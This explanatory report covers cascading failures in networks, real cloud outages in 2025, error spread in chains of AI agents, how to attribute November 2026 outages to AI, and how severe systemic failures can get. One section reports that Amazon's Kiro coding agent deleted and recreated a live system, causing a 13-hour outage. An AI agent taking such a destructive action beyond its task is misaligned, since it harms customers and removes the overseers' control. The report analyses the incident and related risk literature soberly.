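3. One node fails, and the traffic that used it takes the next shortest path.
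4. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails, and the traffic moves again, until no node is overloaded.

How far a failure spreads depends mainly on which node fails first and how unequal the loads are. In networks of about 5,000 nodes where a few nodes had most of the connections, losing the busiest node affected over 60% of the others, even with 20% spare capacity. Losing a random node usually had little effect. When every node had three connections, neither kind of loss caused a cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity.

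*Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) describes a cascade in this model in which the overloaded connections were far from the one that had failed. An operator who watches only the lines next to a failure could miss such overloads.

### When two networks need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; a preprint of a well-known 2010 *Nature* paper) models parts that stop because another network no longer supplies them, which neither earlier model includes. It uses two networks of equal size, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each node needs one particular partner in the other network and must also belong to its own network's core, the one large group of nodes still connected to one another.

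Suppose each node has an average of four connections within its own network, and 40% of the power stations fail at random. Their partner computers fail too, which leaves 60% of each network. Some of the surviving power stations are now cut off from the core and stop, leaving 53%. A power network on its own would lose no more than this. But the partners of the newly lost stations also stop, which cuts off more computers and reduces the core to 43%. The loss of those computers disables more power stations, and the core falls to 39%, then 36%, and keeps shrinking until almost nothing is left.

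A single random network keeps a core as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial failure, where k is the average number of connections per node. Two interdependent random networks need more than 2.455/k. With k = 4, these thresholds are 25% and 61%.

Interdependent networks also collapse abruptly, whereas the core of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing as more nodes fail. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) draws the same contrast. With k = 4, the core of the interdependent pair still contains 31% of all nodes just above the threshold and essentially none just below it, so staff who monitored the core's size would get little warning.

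### How far to trust the models

Real grids are not random networks. In data on two neighbouring grids in the south-eastern United States, one grid averages 2.40 connections per node. By the formula above, a pair of random networks with that average would need 2.455/2.40 = 102% of their nodes working to avoid collapse, so they would collapse even if no node had failed. The real grid works, so an assessor cannot get a safety limit by putting its average into the formula.

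A map of the connections can also mislead when used alone, as Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) concluded in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* after comparing two measures based only on such a map with the size of the resulting blackouts. Electricity divides among all the available routes, whereas traffic in Motter and Lai's model takes the shortest path. Buldyrev's model has no batteries, so a node stops as soon as its partner does. It also assumes that a group of nodes outside the core cannot work, though a town with its own power station might. None of the three models includes repairs.

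Connections can also protect a system from large failures. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models load as grains of sand. A node that holds too many grains passes them to its neighbours, which may then overflow too. In one simulation, increasing the share of nodes with a link to a second network from 0.05% to 7.5% reduced the chance of a large cascade in the first network by 70%, because the second network absorbed some of the load.

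With still more links, large cascades became more common again. The second network could pass its own excess back, and the extra links let the two networks hold more load in total, which made the worst cascades bigger. Each network therefore has a best number of links for avoiding its own large cascades, but choosing that number may lead to larger cascades across the pair. *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks* (2010) calls such models "toy models" that do not perfectly capture electrical grids, so the 7.5% is not a suitable design target.

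Brummitt and Buldyrev reach different conclusions largely because they model different kinds of link. In Brummitt's model, a network in trouble can pass some of its load to another, while in Buldyrev's, the links are dependencies that must be met. The four invented operators have both kinds. The power lines between their regions can help a region that runs short if the others have power to spare. The telephone network's need for electricity provides no such help and lets a power failure spread to the phones. An assessor should ask whether each connection can help a failing part or only adds another way for it to fail.

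### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other organisations, including many that use it to run AI. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in one database service disrupted much of AWS's Northern Virginia region for over 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the trigger to automated processes that interfered with each other, none of which it describes as AI.

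Other computers find the database, DynamoDB, through an address record. One program draws up plans for updating the record, and three copies of another program, in separate locations, carry them out. AWS runs three so that updates continue if one fails. That night, one copy was unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in place, but by the time it applied the plan, a second copy had applied a much newer one and begun deleting old plans. The slow copy overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second copy then deleted that old plan, which left the record empty. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, new connections to the database failed.

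The failure spread to the service that rents out virtual servers. This service keeps a lease on each of its physical machines and uses DynamoDB to renew the leases every few minutes. Existing virtual servers kept running, but as the leases expired, AWS could no longer start new virtual servers.

Engineers restored the address record at 2:25 a.m., but the outage continued. So many leases had expired that attempts to renew them timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited new requests and began restarting parts of the system, and by 5:28 a.m. they had restored all the leases.

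By then a backlog had built up in the system that connects new servers to the network. Some new servers started without a working connection, so they failed automatic health checks and were removed from service, then put back when they passed the next check. This switching overloaded the health checks and caused more removals, including of working equipment. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removals.

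Most services had recovered by 2:20 p.m., 14 hours and 32 minutes after the outage began. The original fault lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes, or 18% of that time. An assessor who considered only how fast AWS could repair the address record would have underestimated the outage's length by a factor of more than five.

The outage also exposed connections that few customers could have known about. For about an hour and a half, customers in every AWS region who used one common type of login could not query Redshift, a data service, because Redshift checked those logins in Northern Virginia. The support website moved to another region, as AWS had planned, but a system that supplied account details gave it invalid data. This locked out legitimate customers, who could not report problems there for nearly three hours.

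### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file that lists the features it uses, and Cloudflare sends a new version of this file to its whole network every few minutes to respond to new attacks.

According to Cloudflare (2025), its staff changed access permissions in a database at 11:05 UTC, which unintentionally caused the query that produced the feature file to return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the limit of 200 in the software that handles web traffic. That software crashed on machine after machine, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages from 11:28, even though the model itself had not made a mistake.

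Diagnosis was slow partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff were updating the database gradually, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down as well, and some engineers suspected an attack on both. Engineers stopped distributing the bad file at 14:24 and replaced it with an old one, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing again.

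Feedback worsened this failure too. The software that records errors used so much processing power that it slowed the network. Most customers could not log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed. When logins worked again, a backlog of attempts overloaded the login system from 14:40 to 15:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

For customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software, the system gave every request a bot score of zero and showed no errors. Those who had set their sites to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. This kind of failure is harder to detect than a crash because every machine appears to be working. An assessor who traces a failure on paper should therefore follow two versions, one in which a part stops and one in which it keeps running and produces wrong results.

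### Errors in chains of AI agents

When AI agents fail, they mostly keep running and pass on wrong output. An agent that misreads a contract still writes a fluent summary, so the next agent gets no signal to stop. If ten agents work in sequence and each independently introduces an error in 2% of tasks, about 18% of the final results (1 − 0.98¹⁰) contain at least one error if none are corrected along the way. If a check catches 70% of the errors in each agent's work, the figure drops to about 6%.

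Errors can also multiply when several agents read the same output. If three agents use a summary and each repeats its mistake 30% of the time, the mistake causes an average of R = 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new ones. If that pattern continues, one mistake becomes ten on average, counting the first. If the agents check the summary against the original document and repeat the mistake only 20% of the time, R falls to 0.6 and the average total falls to 2.5.

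In a 2025 conference paper, Jen-tse Huang and colleagues planted faulty agents in groups of language models to test how the arrangement of agents affects how a failure spreads. The group's performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed two others that also talked to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other arrangements they tested.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared groups of agents with single agents. Groups whose agents worked separately, with no check on their answers before they were combined, amplified errors 17.2 times. Groups with a coordinating agent amplified them 4.4 times. On tasks whose steps depended on one another, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70%. These figures come from benchmark tasks and depend on how the researchers counted errors, so they do not predict what will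 happen in a particular company. They do suggest that adding agents can make a process less reliable and that it matters where the checks are, though a check by a similar model may miss the same errors.

An organisation can measure R in its own chain by planting errors at the start of a copy of the system and searching for them in all later outputs. Suppose 50 planted errors lead to 30 more. Dividing the later errors by the total, as Dobson and colleagues did for power lines, gives R = 30 / 80 = 0.375. On average, each planted error becomes 1.6 errors in total. The assessor knows which errors were planted and can separate them from those that followed, though agents may add similar errors of their own.

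### Removing one node at a time

The dependency inventory already lists who relies on whom. Petit and Lewis recommend examining outside factors that affect the organisation (upstream), human reliability within it, and how its policies affect others (downstream). For each dependency, the assessor adds how long the organisation can manage without it and what people would need to restore it.

The assessor then removes one node on paper and marks everything that stops immediately. Next, the assessor marks the parts that stop when a battery, a stock or a deadline runs out, then whatever depends on those, until nothing further fails. The assessor then puts the node back and repeats the process with another. Testing only the parts that fail most often is not enough, because in Dobson's records only six of the ten lines most involved in starting cascades were also among the ten most involved in the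 later stages.

For the invented operators, part of the result might look like this:

| Node removed | First effect | What limits the time | What recovery needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's largest power station | A is 150 MW short | Minutes | 60 MW of its own, and a telephone to arrange 90 MW from the neighbours |
| The forecast supplier | A, B and C have no forecast | The scheduling deadline | Dispatchers who can still prepare a schedule by hand |
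| The weather service | All four forecasts use old temperatures | Nobody may notice until demand rises | A thermometer, and someone who looks at it |
| A substation that feeds the telephone exchange | The exchange switches to batteries | Four hours | A repair crew that uses the telephone |

The last row contains a loop because the crew repairing the substation relies on the phone exchange, which will fail if the substation stays down too long. Suppose the substation fails at 14:00 and the crew needs five hours to fix it. During the repair, they have to phone the control room several times to confirm that a line is dead before they touch it. At 18:00 the exchange's batteries run out with an hour of work left. The crew now has to drive to the control room for each confirmation, so the last hour of work takes three hours. Power returns at 21:00 instead of 19:00.

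From 18:00 to 21:00, A's dispatcher also has no telephone and no measurements from the grid. If A's largest power station fails during that time, the neighbours may have 180 MW to spare, but the dispatcher cannot ask for it. A passed its test for the loss of a power station only because the test assumed that the telephones would work.

The loop never starts if the batteries last five hours or the crew can finish in four. For every such loop, the assessor compares how long the buffer lasts with how long the repair takes. The assessor should use the slowest plausible repair time rather than the average, because a storm that damages this substation may also damage three others that the same crew has to fix first.

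## Working out what AI contributed to real outages

After an outage, the assessor works backwards from the damage to its causes and has to decide what part AI played. In November 2026, outages hit US air traffic control, several banks, Microsoft's email service and the National Security Agency (NSA). The evidence about AI's role differs from case to case, although some people quickly blamed AI for all the outages.

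### Four questions

An assessor can work out AI's contribution by asking four questions:

1. What triggered the outage?
2. By what path did the failure reach the people it harmed?
3. What did the people involved know at each step?
4. Would the outage have happened without AI?

Whether an outage would have happened without AI depends on what would have replaced the AI. In the invented January shortage, the operators had cut their reserve because the AI's forecasts were usually better than a human's. A human forecaster would have used the same wrong temperatures and probably made a similar error, but the larger reserve would have covered it. The shortage would therefore not have happened without AI, even though the forecasting programs worked as designed.

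The assessor should also note where each answer comes from. An organisation knows its own systems best, but has a reputation to protect. An official may rely on private briefings that nobody else can check. Outside experts often reason from what usually causes such outages. If none of them can answer a question, the assessor should record the answer as unknown.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

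On Friday 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped flights from taking off anywhere in the country. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bryan Bedford, who heads the FAA, explained the cause to Congress on 1 December, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSVN.

The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, was replacing copper lines with fibre-optic ones. This involved new routers, devices that direct messages through a network, which also let the FAA's old equipment communicate with newer equipment. Bedford described these steps:

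1. On 21 October, a technician tried to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. He failed and suspended the work.
2. On 13 November he tried again. The main fibre line had a fault that he did not know about, and it prevented the router from configuring itself.
3. He "ultimately forced it through", as Bedford put it.
4. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, which spread through the network and overwhelmed older routers.
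5. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. At times this affected both the main and the backup lines.

The forced installation was the trigger, and the backup line was part of the path. The technician did not know about the fault, though the failed attempt three weeks earlier might have prompted someone to test the line. Neither Bedford nor L3Harris attributed any of this to AI. According to WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the cause was a physical upgrade unrelated to patching software. On this evidence, the ground stop would have happened without AI. The assessor should still write "no AI identified" rather than "no AI involved", because the FAA is still evaluating its analysis.

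L3Harris emphasised a different cause. In a statement quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, it blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which it said the change from copper to fibre had made worse. Technicians can guard against a bad installation by testing each line before they connect it, but if the routers are incompatible, even a careful technician could set off the same flood during the rest of the upgrade.

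The manufacturers have not settled the question. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new Juniper routers, said it believed its device had worked as the installer configured it. L3Harris said it had asked the manufacturer of the routers that malfunctioned to change their software, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it had received no such request. Cisco, which made the older routers, had not commented. L3Harris and Hewlett Packard Enterprise have a commercial interest in who is blamed. The FAA also has an interest, because the government was using the outage to ask for $50 billion to modernise the system.

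Officials said that technicians had installed these devices at least 68 times before without problems. Even with that record, the true failure rate could be as high as 3/68, or 4.4%, by the rule of thumb for trials in which nothing goes wrong. The FAA plans to convert more than 3,600 routers, so up to about 160 installations could go wrong, though perhaps few would affect the whole network. The clean record is also doubtful, because a router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier had malfunctioned too.

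Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee asked the FAA to investigate further and report to Congress. They wrote that "identifying the device that failed does not establish why it failed", according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Democrats Demand Clear & Fact-Based Answers From DOT, FAA* (2026). They also wanted the FAA to stop installing the routers until it had improved its tests, obtained independent validation and shown that it could reverse a bad installation. Bedford acknowledged "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design and said the FAA was looking for similar flaws elsewhere.

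### Fast discovery and slow testing

AI can also contribute to an outage without touching the system that fails. AI models now find vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit, much faster than people did. Warner compared vulnerabilities to leaks in pipes and said that an organisation that used to find one every month or every three months may now find 100 in a day. Attackers can use similar models, so organisations want to install patches, which are software changes that remove vulnerabilities, before anyone exploits the flaws.

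Testing has not sped up to match. Rob Joyce, a former White House cyber adviser, warned in 2025 that organisations could not patch flaws as fast as AI found them, according to SC Media's *AI identifying weakness is only part of challenge*. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, cites a report that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model.

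Suppose a bank can fully test 20 patches a week, and one in 1,000 fully tested patches causes an outage. The bank can expect about one such outage a year. Then AI starts finding 100 flaws a week. If the bank still tests every patch fully, its backlog of unfixed flaws grows by 80 a week. If it instead installs all 100 patches a week but gives each a fifth of the testing, and one in 200 now causes an outage, it can expect 26 outages a year, because it installs five times as many patches and each is five times as likely to cause an outage.

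Patches can also interfere with one another. Five patches installed on the same night form 10 pairs that could conflict, while 50 patches form 1,225. Testing each patch alone would miss these conflicts, and staff would have more changes to search through if something broke.

The reviewer may not see the danger either. Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. That person can easily end up approving patches without checking them.

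### The bank and NSA outages

A spokesperson for Warner's office told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA outage and to "banking outages". Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages that week. Other people described the same events differently:

| | NSA | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own statement | Service got worse during "scheduled routine maintenance" | JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in its own hardware, unrelated to cybersecurity |
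| Claims by officials | Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the agency was patching a flaw found with a lot of help from AI | Warner's office blamed botched patches |
| Inference by commentators | Anne Neuberger, a former US security official, suspected that several patches had caused it | Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed "a deluge of patches" for some recent outages, without saying which |

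The case for AI's involvement is strongest for the NSA outage. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) describes it as the only recent outage that anyone had explicitly and publicly tied to AI. The NSA's statement did not mention AI, as IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* notes, but it is compatible with Clayton's account because routine maintenance often includes patching. Neuberger's comment adds little because she was making an informed guess. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* quotes her as saying "I suspect that is what occurred here".

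Even if Clayton is right, he has shown only that AI helped people find the flaw and that the agency was patching it, not that the agency rushed. A patch can break a system during routine maintenance even when staff have plenty of time. Without AI, the flaw might have stayed hidden for years, or someone might have found it later and written a patch that failed in the same way. To settle whether the agency rushed, the assessor would need to know how long the NSA normally tests such a patch and how long it tested this one.

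The evidence that AI contributed is weaker for the banks. JPMorgan's bug could have come from a patch, but the bank did not say so. Forlini also mentions a *Washington Sun* report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress that AI-driven patches were to blame. If that testimony became public, it would be better evidence than Senator Warner's view because it would come from the organisations themselves. Warner told WVTF radio (2026) that he had talked to experts at JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA, so his claim has some basis. But he called his assessment preliminary, and his written statement did not name the affected systems or give technical findings. He was also promoting a bill on AI safety at the time. An assessor should record AI's role in the bank outages as plausible but not established.

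### Microsoft's own report

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, was down worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes from 12 November, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Some reports grouped Microsoft with the banks and the NSA, but Microsoft's detailed account, published on 20 November, attributes the outage to a different cause.

The failure began in gateway servers, which handle incoming connections to many of Microsoft's services. In July, Microsoft had started installing a fix with a hidden defect on these servers. Under certain heavy loads, tasks queued for the same resource until the server stopped responding. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and older machines with fewer processor cores, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The fix ran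 for more than three months without trouble.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* describes three other conditions that coincided with the defect on 12 November. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, had moved to the gateway that also served email. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, which by itself would leave each remaining server with about 16% more work (1/0.86). Then North American demand reached its daily peak. As servers failed, their traffic moved to the others and overloaded those too. Eventually more than 80% of the North American servers stopped responding, and the failure spread to other regions.

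Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and AI tools as causes, so on its account the outage would have happened without AI. Microsoft sells AI tools and has an interest in saying this, but it also admitted that its tests had missed the defect and its containment had failed, which makes its account more credible. The dates also support it, because the defective fix preceded the rush of October 2026, which security staff nicknamed "Black October".

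iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* describes an early statement in which a Microsoft executive blamed the missing 14% on an unrelated problem the day before. In its final report, Microsoft instead attributed it to the routine installation of a new version. An assessor who wrote up the case in the first week would have got the cause wrong, so attributions are worth updating when the final report comes out.

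### The Amazon coding tools

In early 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that an AI had acted directly on the system in two AWS outages. Neither was the large outage of October 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on unnamed employees and other people familiar with the events.

In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, an AI coding agent, change a system that customers use to track their costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. The other outage involved a different tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

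Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error", according to Financial Express' *Amazon's AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report*. Amazon said the engineer in the December case had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, saying the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It added that the December outage affected one service in one of its two regions in mainland China, and that the second outage did not affect a customer-facing service.

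The two accounts can both be true. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro triggered the outage by deciding to delete the system, and the engineer's permissions allowed it to do so. Neither engineer needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Nobody has said publicly whether the engineer in the December case saw Kiro's plan before it ran, so the third question remains open.

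To answer the fourth question, the assessor needs to estimate how likely an engineer with the same permissions would have been to delete the system when doing the job by hand. Amazon says an engineer could have done so, but an engineer might have chosen a smaller repair. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Checking this would require comparing the number of outages per 10,000 changes for AI tools and for engineers doing similar work with similar permissions.

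Two outages would be too few to show whether AI tools cause outages more or less often than engineers do. Suppose AI tools made 10,000 changes and caused two outages. The 95% interval for the expected number of outages runs from about 0.2 to 7.2. If engineers cause two outages per 10,000 changes, the AI tools could be several times safer or more than three times as dangerous.

After the December outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Decoder thinks this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the cause was simply user error. The new rule shows that Amazon considered the old approval process too weak, but not whether it privately blamed the person or the AI, since a second reviewer can catch bad decisions by either. Managers may also have added to the pressure on staff. The company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at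 least once a week, according to Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*.

### Whether there were more outages than usual

If AI-driven patching were breaking systems everywhere, total outages should have risen. Rob Karas, an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said his team compared the week's outages with those of the previous 52 weeks. He said outages "were up a little bit" but not significantly (MeriTalk, 2026).

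The number of problem reports that users send to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, mostly reflects how many people an outage affects, so a few very large outages can produce a record week. Walker (2026) reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the site received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year, but recorded only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five.

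Large outages also cluster by chance. If five major outages occur each month, independently of one another, the weekly average is 5 × 7/30 = 1.17, and about 11% of weeks, or roughly six a year, would have three or more. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told Walker that people tend to interpret coincidences as conspiracies. Officials' intuitions don't help settle the question, and accounts of them conflict. WTVR reports that Clayton told Congress his gut feeling was that the outages were a coincidence, while Mother Jones counts him among those who thought they must have a common cause.

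The counts put only a rough limit on how many outages AI could have added. Suppose a normal week has 40 outages and this one had 44. If AI caused the whole increase, it caused 4 of the 44, or 9%, but the count doesn't identify which four. AI could have caused more than four if it also prevented some outages by helping people fix faults. Karas's comparison may also leave out some of the disputed cases. He spoke on Wednesday 18 November, and if he meant the previous calendar week, his figures exclude JPMorgan's outage on Monday the 16th.

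The count is therefore good evidence against a sudden, widespread rise in outages, but it cannot rule out a rushed patch at the NSA or a bank.

### Hurried patches and open flaws

An organisation that slows down to test its patches leaves known flaws open for longer. In his interview with Forlini, Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than a collapse. He sees the current outages as a phase organisations have to go through, and expects the number of new flaws to peak and then fall as they fix the underlying problems. Warner also thinks systems will be safer in the end. They may be right, but in November Mother Jones reported little sign that the discovery of new flaws was slowing.

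Whether to delay a patch for testing depends on how likely an attack is in the meantime. Suppose, in an invented case, that a hurried patch has a 2% chance of causing a $5 million outage, and ten days of testing would reduce that chance to 0.2%. Testing then lowers the expected cost of an outage from $100,000 to $10,000, saving $90,000. But if attackers exploit the flaw during those ten days, the break-in costs $50 million. If the daily chance of a break-in is h, the delay has an expected cost of about 10 × h × $50 million. This is less than the $90,000 saved only if h is below 0.018%, or about one in 5,600.

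If the flaw is on a public website and attackers already know about it, the daily risk is probably higher than that, and the organisation should patch at once. Ten days of testing may well be justified for a flaw on an internal machine that few people can reach. AI makes the decision harder because it helps attackers, which raises the risk of waiting, and also increases the number of patches to test. As Forlini suggests, it can also distort the decision by overstating how serious a flaw is.

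Microsoft's response to its outage involves the same trade-off. According to IBTimes UK, an urgent fix in a separate incident had taken five to six days to reach all its servers, and a senior executive now wants security fixes to go from detection to safe worldwide deployment within an hour. That would give attackers much less time, but it would also leave very little time to find a defect like the July one, which stayed hidden for more than three months of normal use.

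The calculation also covers only one organisation's costs. If twenty banks install the same hurried patch on the same night and it fails, their customers cannot turn to another bank, and the joint outage may cost far more than twenty separate ones. If the banks all wait to install it, one attacker can use the same flaw against all twenty.

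## Judging how severe a systemic failure could become

Customers who lost their email or their bank for a day in November 2026 lost time and money, but few lives depended on either service. Severity has at least three levels, and an assessor should keep them apart:

- A costly outage ends before people run out of anything they need to survive.
- A disaster with many deaths begins when an essential service is still down after its reserves have run out.
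- A lasting loss of the ability to recover means that people cannot rebuild what they had, even over decades.

The number of deaths does not determine whether a failure reaches the third level. Several European countries lost millions of people in the Second World War and still rebuilt.

### Recovery time against reserves

Let R be the time it takes to restore a service and L the time that stocks, backup power and manual work can replace it. If R is longer than L, people go without the service for R − L. When a service needs several things, the first to run out determines L. A hospital with generator fuel for 96 hours but water for 24 has an L of 24 hours, unless more water is delivered.

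Because of this threshold, harm can grow much faster than repair time. If L is 96 hours, a 90-hour repair leaves no gap, but a 180-hour repair leaves a gap of 84 hours.

The harm a power failure does depends heavily on how long it lasts. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33. According to ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, Portugal's transmission grid was working again by 00:22 and Spain's by about 04:00, less than 16 hours after the blackout began. Most of the equipment was intact, and hospitals ran on generators. Press reports at the time linked a handful of deaths to the blackout.

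Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's grid on 20 September 2017. For a 2018 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Nishant Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households and found that they had gone an average of 84 days without electricity. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has long asked them to plan for 96 hours without outside support. The average power cut lasted 21 times as long. Kishore and colleagues estimated 4,645 more deaths than usual by the end of the year (95% interval 793 to 8,498). Households blamed about a third of the deaths after the hurricane on delayed or interrupted medical care.

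The comparison is imperfect because the hurricane also destroyed roads and homes, so nobody can say how many people would have died if only the power had failed. The official count of deaths from the hurricane stayed at 64 for months, until a George Washington University study estimated 2,975. An assessor who relies on the deaths that officials attribute to an outage may therefore miss most of the deaths it caused.

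Most software failures leave equipment intact, as in Spain and Portugal, so a quick recovery is more likely. But an AI that controls machinery could damage it, and a large transformer can take more than a year to replace.

Puerto Rico recovered partly because crews, fuel and money arrived from the US mainland. A failure that affected every country at once would leave no outside help. Whether the disaster became permanent would then depend on which skills, tools and working institutions survived.

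### Accumulated disruptions

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, explains how a society might reach the third level without a single overwhelming event. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or irreversible decline. She calls the usual scenario, an abrupt takeover by a superintelligent AI, the decisive hypothesis. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

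Her thought experiment takes place in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers get in through household devices, governments monitor their citizens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, and people who no longer trust their sources of information turn on one another. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The earlier disruptions lengthen the recovery time, R, and remove outside help.

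The hypothesis is strongest in explaining why a good record of recovery might give no warning of failure. Suppose a country's stocks last 30 days and it can restart its grid in 10. Suppose also that each disruption adds 10% to the restart time because the country loses skilled crews, money or trust. After 11 disruptions, a restart takes 28.5 days, which the stocks still cover. After the twelfth, it takes 31.4 days, so the same blackout would outlast the stocks.

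But the country could also learn from each disruption. If the lessons cut the restart time by 5% each time, it does not cross the threshold until the twenty-fifth disruption, and with a 10% cut it never does. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether damage accumulates faster than people repair it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic only partly supports her reply, because it showed that a shock can reach every country, but societies kept functioning and economies recovered. She leaves it to later research to find the critical thresholds and model the feedback between disruptions.

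### Losing influence while services keep running

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states without any outage revealing the loss, because every service might keep working. The paper gives two reasons why these systems serve people reasonably well. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do all this work better and more cheaply, people would lose both kinds of influence.

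In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes if AI takes over most of that labour. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. For example, if their income rises from 60 to 100 while total output grows from 100 to 1,000, they are two thirds richer, but their share drops from 60% to 10%. In absolute disempowerment, businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and materials until many cannot afford basic needs.

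This can happen without any AI seeking power. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that does not, and a state may fear falling behind its rivals. Some remedies shift the problem rather than solve it. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy food, but the government they rely on no longer needs them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) divides the economic part of this argument into three steps: capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs to it, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. An assessor can check each step separately. The last step does not follow if governments redistribute enough of the profits, although people might still lose their influence.

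Kulveit and colleagues support the political part of their argument with an analogy to rentier states, which live on revenue such as oil money and so need less from their citizens. The evidence about these states is disputed. In a 2011 paper, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they may be a mild version of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

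### Tail risks

Kolt and colleagues base their concern about tail risks, the risks of rare events far worse than the usual ones, on complexity theory, without assuming a particular scenario. They treat interconnectedness as a central factor in severity because it lets small faults spread. An AI that works in a closed setting probably poses less severe risks than one that runs a wastewater plant. If the AI running the plant malfunctioned, it could release untreated sewage and harm people and marine life elsewhere.

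Past losses can be a poor guide to such a system. Suppose 999 outages in 1,000 cost $1 million and one costs $10 billion. The average cost is about $11 million, but an organisation that has had 100 outages has a 90% chance of never having had a $10 billion one, in which case it would estimate the average at $1 million.

Kolt and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for defining systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", because many cascades are hard to foresee. Their own examples of AI disrupting infrastructure are hypothetical. Complexity theory gives good reasons to expect rare extreme events, but we can't use it to determine whether the worst plausible event for a given system is a week of disruption or the end of a civilisation.

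### The "normal technology" reply

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to have more time than these arguments suggest. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electric power because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work.

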